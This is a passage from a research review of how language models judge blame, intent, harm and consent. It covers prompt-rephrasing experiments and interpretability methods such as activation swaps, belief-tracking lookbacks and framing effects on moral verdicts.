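| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |

As in Sommers's story about Brett and the medical students, people saw more consent after the lie that mattered more to the victim. The models reproduced this pattern on average. Seven of the eight rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference. But the effect on consent was only a third as large as in people, and the models' ratings were low after either lie. These low ratings are closer to the standard philosophical view, that deception invalidates consent, than to ordinary opinion. A yes-or-no consent variable would probably be "no" for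 both stories, so it would not capture the difference between them.

The models in Almeida and colleagues' study departed further from the human pattern. They judged Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's stories, in which someone consents to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search of their home. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat all considered consent less valid when someone was able to think the decision through but didn't, whereas people had not. The models also disagreed about how valid the consent was. Across all the stories, GPT-4's average rating was 6.2 out of 7 and Llama 2 Chat's was 2.2.

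In these experiments, models' ratings of consent depend on what a person agreed to and in what circumstances. None of the experiments measures how consent affects the verdict on the other party, so they provide no estimate of the consent term in the sum model.

### Changing the telling but not the facts

A verdict that depends on intent and harm should stay the same when only the narration changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the core conflict. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone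 or no one was at fault, or answered that they couldn't give a verdict.

| Change | Same moral facts? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None: the same prompt run three times | yes | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence altered, added or removed | yes | 7.5% |
| Retold as an ordinary first-person or third-person story | yes | 24.3% |
| A persuasive remark added, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | arguably not | 10.8% |
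| Explanation requested before the verdict | yes | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | yes | 22.5% |
| No instructions, so that the model gives free-form advice | yes | 55.0% |

Small edits changed the verdict about as often as asking again did. Retelling the story changed it three times as often. The effect of a persuasive remark is harder to interpret, because other people's opinions could count as evidence about what happened.

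In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models said that no one was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the question, those three blamed him, although his intentions and the harm were the same in both versions.

The 55% for free-form advice is probably too high, because another model sorted the advice into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66% of the time. Still, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38% to 9% when the models could answer freely, which is too large a change for sorting errors alone to explain. Longer deliberation did not solve the problem either, since four reasoning models changed 19% of their verdicts when the format changed.

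Swap experiments avoid some of this instability because researchers can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, which removes random variation between samples. But these experiments usually rely on a single question format, and the results may not carry over to a model that is giving advice. The base and source prompts should also have the same narrator. If one story is in the first person and the other in the third, a swap meant to transfer Mara's intent may also transfer the point of view.

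Verdicts are also more fragile when the case is less clear. In the Reddit experiment, content changes altered 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault, but only 9% of verdicts that the other party was at fault. Changes in wording probably wouldn't alter the verdict on Mara's stabbing of Tom. An accident in which she was a little careless is more likely to be borderline. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts that vary between identical runs are also the most likely to change when the story is rewritten. Running each base story several times would therefore identify the stories to treat with caution.

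Changes to the context can also shift verdicts in a consistent direction. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent some harm, for example by killing the leader of a gang to save hostages. They then changed each dilemma in up to three ways:

- They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life.
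- They described the victims' suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning "terrified screams".
- They replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family.

The number of people affected and the main outcomes stayed the same, so the first two changes make existing facts more prominent, while the third adds a fact that many people consider morally relevant. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A shift of that size reverses a verdict only if the model's initial probability of breaking the rule was fairly close to 50%.

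In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with family had the largest effect, at 12 points, and spelling out the benefit had the smallest, at 8. Most models instead responded most strongly to the spelled-out benefit. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict its agreement with them on these shifts. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, matched people's preferences on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct matched people's preferences on 45% of the dilemmas, and its correlation was slightly negative.

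Vivid suffering can affect models' verdicts, so it can confound any swap of harm. If Tom is screaming in the source story and the base story mentions no injury, the swap may transfer the model's representation of the screaming rather than of the injury. A better source story would describe his injury in the same flat tone as the rest of the story.

### What answers can reveal about computation

Prompt experiments are useful for ruling out high-level causal models. If a verdict doesn't change when the story changes from an accident to a deliberate act, intent makes no overall difference to that verdict, unless two effects cancel out. A causal model in which intent affects the verdict is then wrong for that network, and there is little point in searching the network's hidden states for directions that fit it.

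A verdict that does change is harder to interpret. The two versions of Knobe's story are identical except that the programme will "harm" the environment in one and "help" it in the other. A network that had only learned to associate "harm" with "intentional" would give the same answers as GPT-4, 100% and 0%, and so would one that worked out what the chairman knew and cared about and then applied a strict rule. The story has also been famous among philosophers for two decades, so the models may have learned the usual answer in training.

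Kilov and colleagues found that six models did at least as well as non-expert people at identifying the morally relevant features of vignettes from published studies. But on 12 new scenarios, which the researchers wrote to bury the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than people. A model whose verdict responds to intent in a three-sentence vignette might therefore miss the same intent in a long, cluttered one.

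Asking the model about the intermediate steps doesn't solve the problem. In Almeida and colleagues' version of the Knobe experiment, each model first rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved and then said whether he had acted intentionally. The answer about intent may have depended on the answer about blame. Wu and Dreher had models rate motives and character in the same reply, and they stress that a link between such ratings is not evidence of how a model computes either one. A network could judge the character first and then produce motives to match. To find out which comes first, a researcher has to change the network's representation of the motive and see whether the character rating changes too.

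A swap may also tell us little if changing the prompt itself barely changes the verdict. Suppose rewriting Mara's accident as a deliberate act raises the log-odds of blame only from −2 to −1. Even a swap that transfers her intent perfectly should then add only about 1, which could be hard to distinguish from the effect of copying random directions. Models exaggerate some effects seen in human judgments and shrink others, so the researcher has to measure the effect of changing the prompt in the network under study, with the same stories and question format as in the swaps.

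## Can a character's mental state be swapped inside a model?

A model of blame needs a variable for the agent's state of mind. In Cushman's experiments, the most important mental state was belief, such as whether Jenny thought the heat would reach her partner's hand. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, ran the most complete set of swaps on such a variable. They wrote down a causal model of how a language model works out what a character believes and tested it piece by piece. Their experiments cover the swapping part of the full test but not the moral part, because all of their questions are about beliefs rather than blame.

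### Who filled which cup

In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. The instructions say that characters have beliefs only about things they did themselves or could see, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown". Some versions add whether each character can see what the other is doing.

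Prakash and colleagues wrote new stories because existing ones tend to become incoherent when one fact changes. If a story describes a flood after someone opens a gate, the flood makes no sense with the gate closed. Blame vignettes have the same problem, since changing Mara's intent can make the rest of her story implausible.

Most of the experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about who can see whom and 92% with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Dasdan and colleagues' moral experiments, scored only 72% and 31%. Because it often gets beliefs wrong, it is poorly suited to the search for a belief variable.

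### The lookback mechanism

A language model processes the story before the question, so it doesn't yet have information about which facts it will need. Prakash and colleagues propose that it labels each character, object and drink by whether it came first or second, and uses these labels to find the facts later. Bob, the bottle and the beer are labeled "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are labeled "second".

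In a mechanism called a lookback, the model copies a label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings the payload to the later token. A cloakroom works similarly, with the same number on the ticket and the hanger.

Two lookbacks answer the question about Carla's cup:

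1. While processing the story, the model adds the labels "second character, second object" to the hidden state at "coffee". These are the address, and "second drink" is the payload.
2. "Carla" and "cup" in the question supply a pointer, "second character, second object", to the last token of the prompt. It matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
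3. "Second drink" now becomes a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee" and retrieves the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

Between steps 2 and 3, the last token should therefore contain the position of the right drink but not yet its name.

### One swap from start to finish

The base prompt is the story above, and the correct answer is "coffee". In the source prompt, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with, say, water. The question is the same, but the correct answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token, a colon, from the source into the base, one layer at a time.

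If the copied state contains only "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer". If the answer lookback has already happened, the copied state contains the word "tea", and the model should give that as its answer.

Both predictions were right. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 of the model's 80 layers consistently changed the answer to "beer". Swaps after layer 56 changed it to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to look up the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

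"Beer" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so the swap can't have copied it from the source's answer. The swap between the accident and the splinter story also rules out this kind of copying. A researcher who swapped only the late layers would transfer the answer perfectly but learn nothing about the steps before it.

### Testing the other steps

Prakash and colleagues tested the remaining steps with swaps at other tokens. The layers are those where the swap had its predicted effect in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

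| What the swap changes | Where | Predicted change | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of the characters and objects | Their names in the story, with the drink words held fixed | "coffee" to "beer" | 20–34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | The two drink words | "coffee" to "beer" | 33–38 |
| Whether one character can see the other | The sentence that says so | "unknown" to a drink | 10–23 |
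| What the model retrieved from that sentence | The question and answer tokens | "unknown" to a drink | after 31 |

For the second row, the source story has the same two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the hidden states at "beer" and "coffee" with those at the same words in the source. Because the words are identical, only information about their place in the story can have changed the answer. Researchers studying blame could likewise copy the hidden state at "cuts" in one story to "cuts" in another.

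The first swap works only if the researchers hold the drink words fixed. Otherwise the new labels change both the address and the pointer, which still match, so the answer stays "coffee". Similarly, between layers 24 and 31, swapping only the visibility sentence or only the later tokens has little effect, but swapping both works. A failed swap of Mara's intent at a single token would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

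Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but they copied only whole hidden states in these models, whereas in Llama-3-70B-Instruct they also swapped small subspaces. They then tried some of the swaps on BigToM, a set of more natural stories by other researchers. The pointer again appeared at about layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, but in substantially different subspaces. The model seems to use the same method in both sets of stories but store the information in different directions. If the same is true of intent, directions learned from knife stories could fail on gossip stories even though the model judges both in the same way.

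### A belief or just a fact?

In the restaurant stories, a character is either right about a drink or has no belief about it, so the model could answer by looking up what is in the cup and checking whether Carla knows. But blame often depends on false beliefs, as when Mara drives a knife into a flour sack without realising Tom's arm is behind it. BigToM includes false beliefs, but its stories allow fewer kinds of swap.

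Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality. In a typical prompt, Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, and the model has to give either the colour she believes it is or the real one. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

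They first looked for directions that control which colour the model gives for Anna's belief. Swapping along these directions changed answers about the real colour almost as much, at 87% to 95% of the full effect. The directions apparently encode a colour but not whether it is believed or real. In one of the Qwen models, a probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief or the reality clause, so the model contained that information, but not in the directions that controlled the answer.

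A second set of directions, at the end of the question, determines which of the two colours the model reports. When the researchers copied these from a prompt about someone's belief about another object, the answer always switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never to the other object's colour. Removing these directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%. The prompts are short and formulaic, and one of the secondary controls failed in the Qwen models, but the main result held in all three model families.

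A swap meant to change what Mara believes is behind the sack might therefore also change what the model treats as actually there. As with intent and harm, the researcher can check by asking the model, after the swap, both what Mara believes is behind the sack and what is really there.

Vignettes can state a belief outright or leave the reader to infer it from what the character saw. Steele and colleagues found that, in models without instruction tuning, directions learned from one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of their usual effect on the other. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, directions learned from stated beliefs had only 47% of their usual effect on inferred ones. Results from stories that state that Mara acted "on purpose" may therefore not fully apply to stories that only imply it.

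### Removing the parts that respond to moral intent

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. They gave 20 language models stories that require reasoning about someone's mind and control stories that don't. For each unit (one number in a layer's output), they compared its values on the two kinds of story at the last token before the answer. They then set the units that differed most, up to 1% of the total, to zero and measured how well the model still did on tests of social reasoning. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of the least responsive units.

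One of the four sets of stories concerns moral intent. In one example, Anna has seen cracks and a warning sign on a cliff ledge and believes it could be deadly, but she urges her friend to step onto it. The friend dies, and the model has to classify Anna's action as permissible or forbidden. In the control story, Anna steps onto the ledge herself while taking a photo and dies, and the question is whether that was a good or a bad idea.

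The two stories differ in much more than intent. The victim changes, only one story mentions Anna's belief, and only one question is about morality. Units that respond differently to the two stories could be responding to any of these differences.

The table shows how removing the units affects performance on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or feel. The numbers are regression coefficients, not percentage points, and higher numbers mean a larger loss of accuracy.

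| Stories used to find the units | Loss of accuracy | Loss beyond that from control units |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Irony and deceit | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 |

Removing the moral-intent units reduced accuracy, but no more than removing the control units did. The negative difference in the last row is also compatible with zero. The moral-intent units responded consistently to new stories of the same kind, so the method hadn't picked them at random. They may still matter for moral judgments, which the tests didn't measure.

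The results for the first two rows are better evidence that some units support reasoning about minds. But removing those units also damaged the models' ability to track which object is in which box. This fits the lookback experiments, where models answer questions about beliefs largely by tracking who did what to which object.

Tsvilodub and colleagues note that removing units gives only coarse information about what they do. A zeroed unit may have represented a belief, or may only have helped the model use one.

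### Who caused it, and how does that feel?

Appraisal theory, a psychological theory of emotion, has a similar structure to theories of blame. It holds that people's emotions depend on how they evaluate a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it. An unpleasant event tends to produce anger if someone else caused it and guilt if you caused it yourself. Most theories of blame also require a representation of who caused what.

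Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this with short descriptions of real events whose writers had rated their own emotions and their appraisals of the event. One writer described a housemate coming at them with a knife and labelled the emotion fear. The researchers trained probes to read appraisals from the hidden states of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They took the direction for each appraisal, removed what it shared with the others, and added the remainder to the hidden state at layer 9 of 16.

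Increasing "someone else caused this" made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it led to more "guilt". Combining changes had roughly the effects that the theory predicts. For example, making an event more pleasant while reducing other people's role in it led to more "pride" but not more "joy". This pattern appeared only in the middle layers. Changes in early layers had effects that made little psychological sense, and changes in late layers had much weaker effects.

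These results all come from steering. Tak and colleagues also copied hidden states between descriptions in ten models, but those swaps transferred the emotion itself, which is the model's answer. They acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals instead.

An interchange intervention could help settle this. Suppose the base prompt describes someone who left a gate open and lost their dog, and the source prompt describes a friend throwing a surprise party. The answers might be "guilt" and "joy". If the researcher copies only the representation of who caused the event from the source to the base, the dog's escape becomes someone else's fault. The answer should then be "anger", which, like "beer" in the restaurant example, is the answer to neither prompt.

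### From belief to blame

The lookback experiments show that researchers can swap what a model uses to answer a question about someone's belief. The model may not use the same thing to decide whether that person is to blame. In the lookback account, the names in the question supply the pointer, and the model retrieves a belief because the question asks for it. "Is Mara to blame?" doesn't mention her beliefs. The model might retrieve them anyway, or it might rely on something it worked out earlier in the story, so it makes sense to start with swaps at the words of the story, which both questions share.

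Information that is easy to read from a model's hidden states can be hard to use to change the model's behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests models that reason in text before choosing an action. From the last 12 tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict fairly well how strongly the model would favour one action over the others. But copying a small subspace of the hidden state from another run never produced the intended action. Copying the entire hidden state at all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of pairs of runs at the best layer. The model may still use the information in a way that these swaps didn't affect.

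A direct test for blame would need a story where a false belief excuses someone. In the base story, Mara dresses Tom's salad from a bottle that she reasonably believes contains oil, but it contains cleaning fluid and he falls ill. In the source story, she believes a bottle contains cleaning fluid and uses it to mop the floor. She isn't to blame in either story. If the researcher copies her belief from the source into the base, she knowingly puts cleaning fluid on Tom's salad, and the model's answer to whether she is to blame should change to "yes".

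After the swap, the researcher would ask what Mara believes is in the bottle, what is really in it, and whether she is to blame. If only the first answer changes, the model can report the new belief without using it in the verdict. But it might also have failed to infer from "the bottle contains cleaning fluid" that Mara expected Tom to get hurt, and the belief affects blame only if the model makes that inference. Asking whether she expected Tom to get hurt would help show whether the model made it.

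## Do the activations that move verdicts carry harm and consent, or general evaluation and tone?

Copying activations from one story into another can change a model's moral verdict without transferring any moral factor, such as harm or consent. Suppose that in one story Tom asks Mara to shave his head, and in another she shaves it while he sleeps. If a researcher copies part of the hidden state from the second story into the first and the model now blames Mara, the copied part may represent Tom's lack of consent. But it may represent only that something bad has happened, which would also be true in a story about a burnt cake, or that the second story has a more hostile tone.

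Two studies from 2026 copied activations between moral prompts and examined what those activations contained. Neither used a theory of blame to predict the result of each swap, so they ran only part of the full test.

### Moral verdicts and other verdicts

Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information into a token's hidden state from earlier tokens. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest of their 14 models, has 512 heads. To test whether the heads that affect moral verdicts respond specifically to moral content, they needed comparison prompts that call for other kinds of verdict. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which changing one to three tokens makes one phrase worse than the other.

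| Kind of pair | Number | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | comforting a crying child | mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting the tent before a camping trip | forgetting the tent |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting the host at a party | avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming a mansion's hedges | hacking the hedges |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | trusting the statistic |
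| No conduct to judge | 40 | a harvest after steady rain | a harvest after severe drought |

The moral pairs differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. Five annotators rated how much each difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence averaged 0.2.

Each phrase appeared in a prompt ending in "is morally" or only "is". For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the worse version but copied the output of one head from the run on the better version. They did this for every head in turn and measured how much the verdict changed. The verdict was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. They then turned each effect into a share:

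share of a head = size of its effect / total size of all heads' effects on that pair.

An earlier search identified the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. If these heads respond to moral content, their share of the effect should be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms. The table compares their shares on different kinds of pair. A ratio of 1 means the ten heads matter equally for the two kinds being compared.

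| Comparison | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Morality against the four other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The four other norms against good or bad luck for a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| The four other norms against things and situations | 1.19 | 1.21 |

The 97.5% confidence intervals in the first row are 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96. Both fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range Liga and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference. The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either, since without it their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

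The second row comes from 58 extra pairs in which something happens to a person but there is no conduct to judge, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads mattered as much for these pairs as for pairs about rudeness or carelessness. A swap that transferred only what these heads carry could therefore make the model evaluate a story more negatively without transferring anything about what Mara did or what Tom agreed to.

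To test whether the verdicts depend on these heads, Liga and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all prompts. The difference between the verdicts on the two versions of a moral pair fell by a median of 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it. On pairs about other norms, it fell by 28% and 21%. On 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, replacing the ten heads' output reduced the difference between verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

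The models could still tell most of the acceptable ETHICS scenarios from the unacceptable ones. In the prompt with "morally", the chance that a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one fell only from 90% to 86%. This test shows that the heads matter in sentences by other writers. It doesn't show that they are specific to morality, because all of the scenarios concern morality.

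The effect of the ten heads also depends on the form of the answer. When models chose between the two versions of a moral pair by answering A or B, these heads had a larger effect than every random set in only six of the 14 models. A yes-or-no question about blame might therefore also depend on other heads.

### Why so many components look moral

Liga and colleagues' first search greatly overstated how much of each network was specific to morality. The reasons for this error would apply equally to a search for harm or consent.

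In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on pairs about things such as the weather in Paris. It would be surprising if so many heads specialised in morality. Copying almost any head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, by an average factor of 2.25, so comparing raw effects mostly measured a difference between the two sets of prompts. Comparing each head's share of the total effect removes this difference, because the shares add up to one for every pair.

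The moral prompts also ended in "is morally", while most of the comparison prompts ended in "is typically", so the difference in wording could be mistaken for a difference in moral content. The researchers tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. They took 91 features that seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts and swapped the prompts' endings.

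| Content | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |
| Neutral | its own ending | 0.001 |

The features mostly depended on the last word. Features that seem to separate stories with consent from stories without it could likewise depend only on how the stories end.

Testing heads on new pairs avoids the exaggerated effects that come from reusing the pairs on which they were selected. But heads chosen on one kind of prompt can still favour that kind, because the effects of any two kinds of prompt are spread somewhat differently across the heads. Liga and colleagues therefore chose ten heads using half of the moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured new moral pairs by a factor of 1.04,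 and the heads chosen on other norms favoured new pairs of that kind by 1.01. Without "morally", the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Selecting heads for morality therefore didn't produce a more specialised set than selecting them for manners and prudence.

The equivalent test for consent would be to choose heads using some consent pairs, test them on others, and repeat the procedure with another concept, such as honesty. If the "consent heads" are no more specific than the "honesty heads", the name is misleading.

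### The small part specific to morality

The models do represent which norm is at stake. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then asked them to complete "is a matter of" for each phrase. The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

This information had only a small effect on verdicts. In the eight models with up to three billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction in the hidden state leads to moral words rather than words for the other norms. Removing, reversing or exchanging that direction weakened moral verdicts more than others in seven of the eight models, mostly by 2% to 11%. This happened only when the prompt didn't contain "morally". In four Llama models, replacing the activity of a few hundred neurons with its average reduced the difference between moral versions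 by 5% to 9% and left other verdicts almost unchanged.

These neurons may respond to the usual topics of moral stories rather than to harm borne by someone else. Liga and colleagues checked this with "twins", matched sets of phrases that describe the same act but change who suffers from it, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the neurons' activity weakened the verdict on harm to others by 5.9% and on harm to oneself by 5.4%. Only the two eight-billion-parameter Llama models showed a larger effect for harm to others, by one or two percentage points.

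The verdicts depended on who bore the harm. The difference between the better and worse versions was larger for harm to others in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. Something in these models therefore makes harm to others count for more, but the components that Liga and colleagues found account for little of this effect.

A direction shared by all kinds of judgment had a much stronger effect. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for worse versions from the average for better ones, and added the result to the hidden states of new prompts. In all 14 models, this raised the evaluation of moral conduct, other conduct and things by between 40% and 240% of the usual difference between a pair's two versions.

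This is a problem for anyone who trains distributed alignment search (DAS) to find consent. In ordinary stories, consent usually goes with a better evaluation, so the shared direction would produce many of the right verdicts. Intervening on it would change the verdict on Mara shaving Tom's head, but it would also change the verdict on a drought, where consent doesn't apply.

### Harm and consent within the moral pairs

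Some of Liga and colleagues' moral pairs differ in harm and others in consent, but they report no separate figures for either, even in their appendices. Within morality, they compare only pairs about care with the other moral pairs. Between 13 and 1,900 neurons, depending on the model and prompt, responded differently to the two groups.

By comparison, two random halves of the moral pairs usually differed in at most two neurons, while moral pairs differed from other norms in 180 to 47,000. But stories about care also tend to have different subjects, such as children and injuries. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell from these counts whether the difference is in moral standard or in topic.

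The released pairs and results would let someone calculate the ten heads' share for consent alone. The estimate would be rough, because if the 80 moral pairs were evenly divided among harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, only about 13 would concern consent. It would also cover only differences in consent within a short phrase, whereas a theory of blame predicts how consent combines with what the agent intended and what happened.

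The most useful pairs for testing consent would differ only in a neutral word that changes the verdict, as "with permission" and "without permission" do. Liga and colleagues wrote 80 such pairs about moral and other norms, changing words such as "with", "before" or a number, and kept 73 after three language models checked them. In two Llama models, the neurons that seemed specific to morality still affected moral verdicts more than verdicts about other norms. In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing these neurons' activity weakened the moral verdict by 6% and strengthened the others by 1%. So the effect doesn't come only from emotional words like "mocking", although these pairs also mix consent with other factors.

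### The same event told with sympathy or condemnation

In the ICML workshop paper *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined how the way an event is told affects the verdict. They wrote three versions of each of 50 events from *Attack on Titan* and 50 from *Game of Thrones*: one sympathetic, one condemning and one abstract. They asked whether the actions were justified and compared the scores for "yes" and "no".

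The main model was Gemma-3-4B, in a pretrained version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further as an assistant. In the instruction-tuned version, the log-odds of "yes" were 12.18 higher on average after the sympathetic telling. In the pretrained version they were 0.04 higher, which was not statistically significant. An increase of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 195,000, but some very large shifts raise this average. The median increase was 6.83, which multiplies the odds by about 900. In nine other instruction-tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the average shift ranged from 3.60 to 17.75.

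A probe could tell the condemning and sympathetic tellings apart with 92% accuracy in the pretrained version and 97% in the instruction-tuned one. The pretrained version therefore contains the information but, according to Konrad and colleagues, doesn't use it in its judgment. To see what tuning changed, they compared the direction from the average condemning telling to the average sympathetic one with the direction from "no" to "yes" at the output. In the pretrained version, these were almost at right angles in every layer. In the instruction-tuned version, the angle shrank to about 72 degrees at layer 25 of 34, so a more sympathetic telling also moved the hidden state towards "yes".

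The pretrained version may not have been giving verdicts. It had no training in answering questions, and the study doesn't test whether its "yes" and "no" scores change with anything else in the stories. Liga and colleagues gave seven pretrained models sentences to complete instead of yes-or-no questions, and the models favoured the better versions of moral pairs. In six of the seven, the effects were spread across the heads in much the same way as in the instruction-tuned version. Pretrained models can therefore use moral differences in some formats, although Liga and colleagues tested different models on much shorter texts.

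Each swap copied the whole hidden state at the last token of one telling into the model's run on the other. At layer 20, copying from the condemning telling into the sympathetic one closed 89% of the gap between their usual scores, while copying in the opposite direction closed 52%. Konrad and colleagues suggest that the model condemns by default on these prompts, which would make its scores easier to move towards condemnation than away from it. The figures cover the 83 events where the two tellings' scores differed by at least 2.

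Because the swaps copied the whole hidden state, they don't show which part of it affected the verdict. The researchers therefore found the four directions along which the tellings differed most and removed any overlap with the direction from "no" to "yes". They then deleted these four directions from the hidden state. The table shows how much this reduced the difference between the tellings, compared with deleting only the "no"-to-"yes" direction or four random ones.

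| Layer | Four directions of the telling | Direction from "no" to "yes" | Largest effect of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 20% | 23% |
| 25 | 82% | 65% | 5% |
| 28 | 52% | 81% | 29% |

At layer 20, the difference between the tellings depends on something other than an already formed "yes" or "no". By layer 28, the answer direction matters more. This resembles the restaurant experiment, where the last token held a drink's position before it held the drink's name. It remains unclear whether the four directions at layer 20 represent facts about the event or a general evaluation that the network has not yet turned into an answer.

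Ten heads in layers 23 to 25 accounted for 59% of the shift. Konrad and colleagues selected the heads and the four directions using the same 100 events they tested them on, which probably makes both look more important than they are.

Their other checks suggest general evaluation at the output. In the instruction-tuned model, the direction between tellings also aligned with "good" against "bad" and "true" against "false", but not with "cat" against "dog". At the input, pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music and weather produced almost no alignment at layer 25, even when the question asked whether the actions were justified. The effect therefore isn't just a response to pleasant words. The study didn't compare tellings that involve other norms, such as a sympathetic and a scornful account of a bad chess move, so it can't show that the effect is specific to morality.

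### Did the retellings change only the tone?

The examples Konrad and colleagues published suggest that the versions of each event differ in their facts as well as their framing, although the researchers treat them as different framings of the same facts.

In one event from *Attack on Titan*, a man unleashes a weapon that kills most of the world's population. He narrates the sympathetic version, in which every nation has agreed to exterminate his people and he has found no other way to save them. A refugee boy killed by the weapon narrates the condemning version, which leaves out the threat of extermination and adds that the man knew what he would do to the boy. The abstract version states that a smaller attack would have been enough. The three versions differ in the man's reasons, his alternatives and what readers learn about his knowledge.

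Two versions of an event from *Game of Thrones* differ in consent and even in whose action is being judged. In the sympathetic version, the servant Hodor holds a door against attackers to save a girl and doesn't hesitate. In the condemning version, the family he serves uses him to hold the door, and he neither understands the task nor could have refused it. "Are these actions justified?" most naturally refers to Hodor's bravery in the first version and to the family's conduct in the second, so a person could answer differently without being inconsistent.

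For ten events, the researchers matched the tellings in style, length and emotional vocabulary. The shift was still 10.78, and all ten events moved in the expected direction. They take this as evidence against an effect of style. The most likely cause is then what each version says or leaves out about the event, which would make the result less about tone and more about reasons, knowledge and consent.

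The model may also recognise the stories. When the researchers replaced names and distinctive terms in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* events, the average shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19.

For 17 of the 100 events, the sympathetic version made "yes" less likely. In 15 of these, the narrator is the wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent looking back on the abuse. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the model's answer depends more on the action than on the narrator's attitude. A wrongdoer who narrates may also reveal that the act was deliberate, which the sympathetic tone does not excuse.

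Separating tone from intent would require at least four versions of each event. Mara's cut could be accidental or deliberate, and each could be described warmly or coldly, but every version would mention the same reasons, alternatives and injury. The cue-reversed vignettes apply the same principle to single words. The four directions would carry tone if they still affected the verdict when only the tone changed. If they affected it only when Mara's intent changed, Konrad and colleagues would have found something closer to a moral factor.

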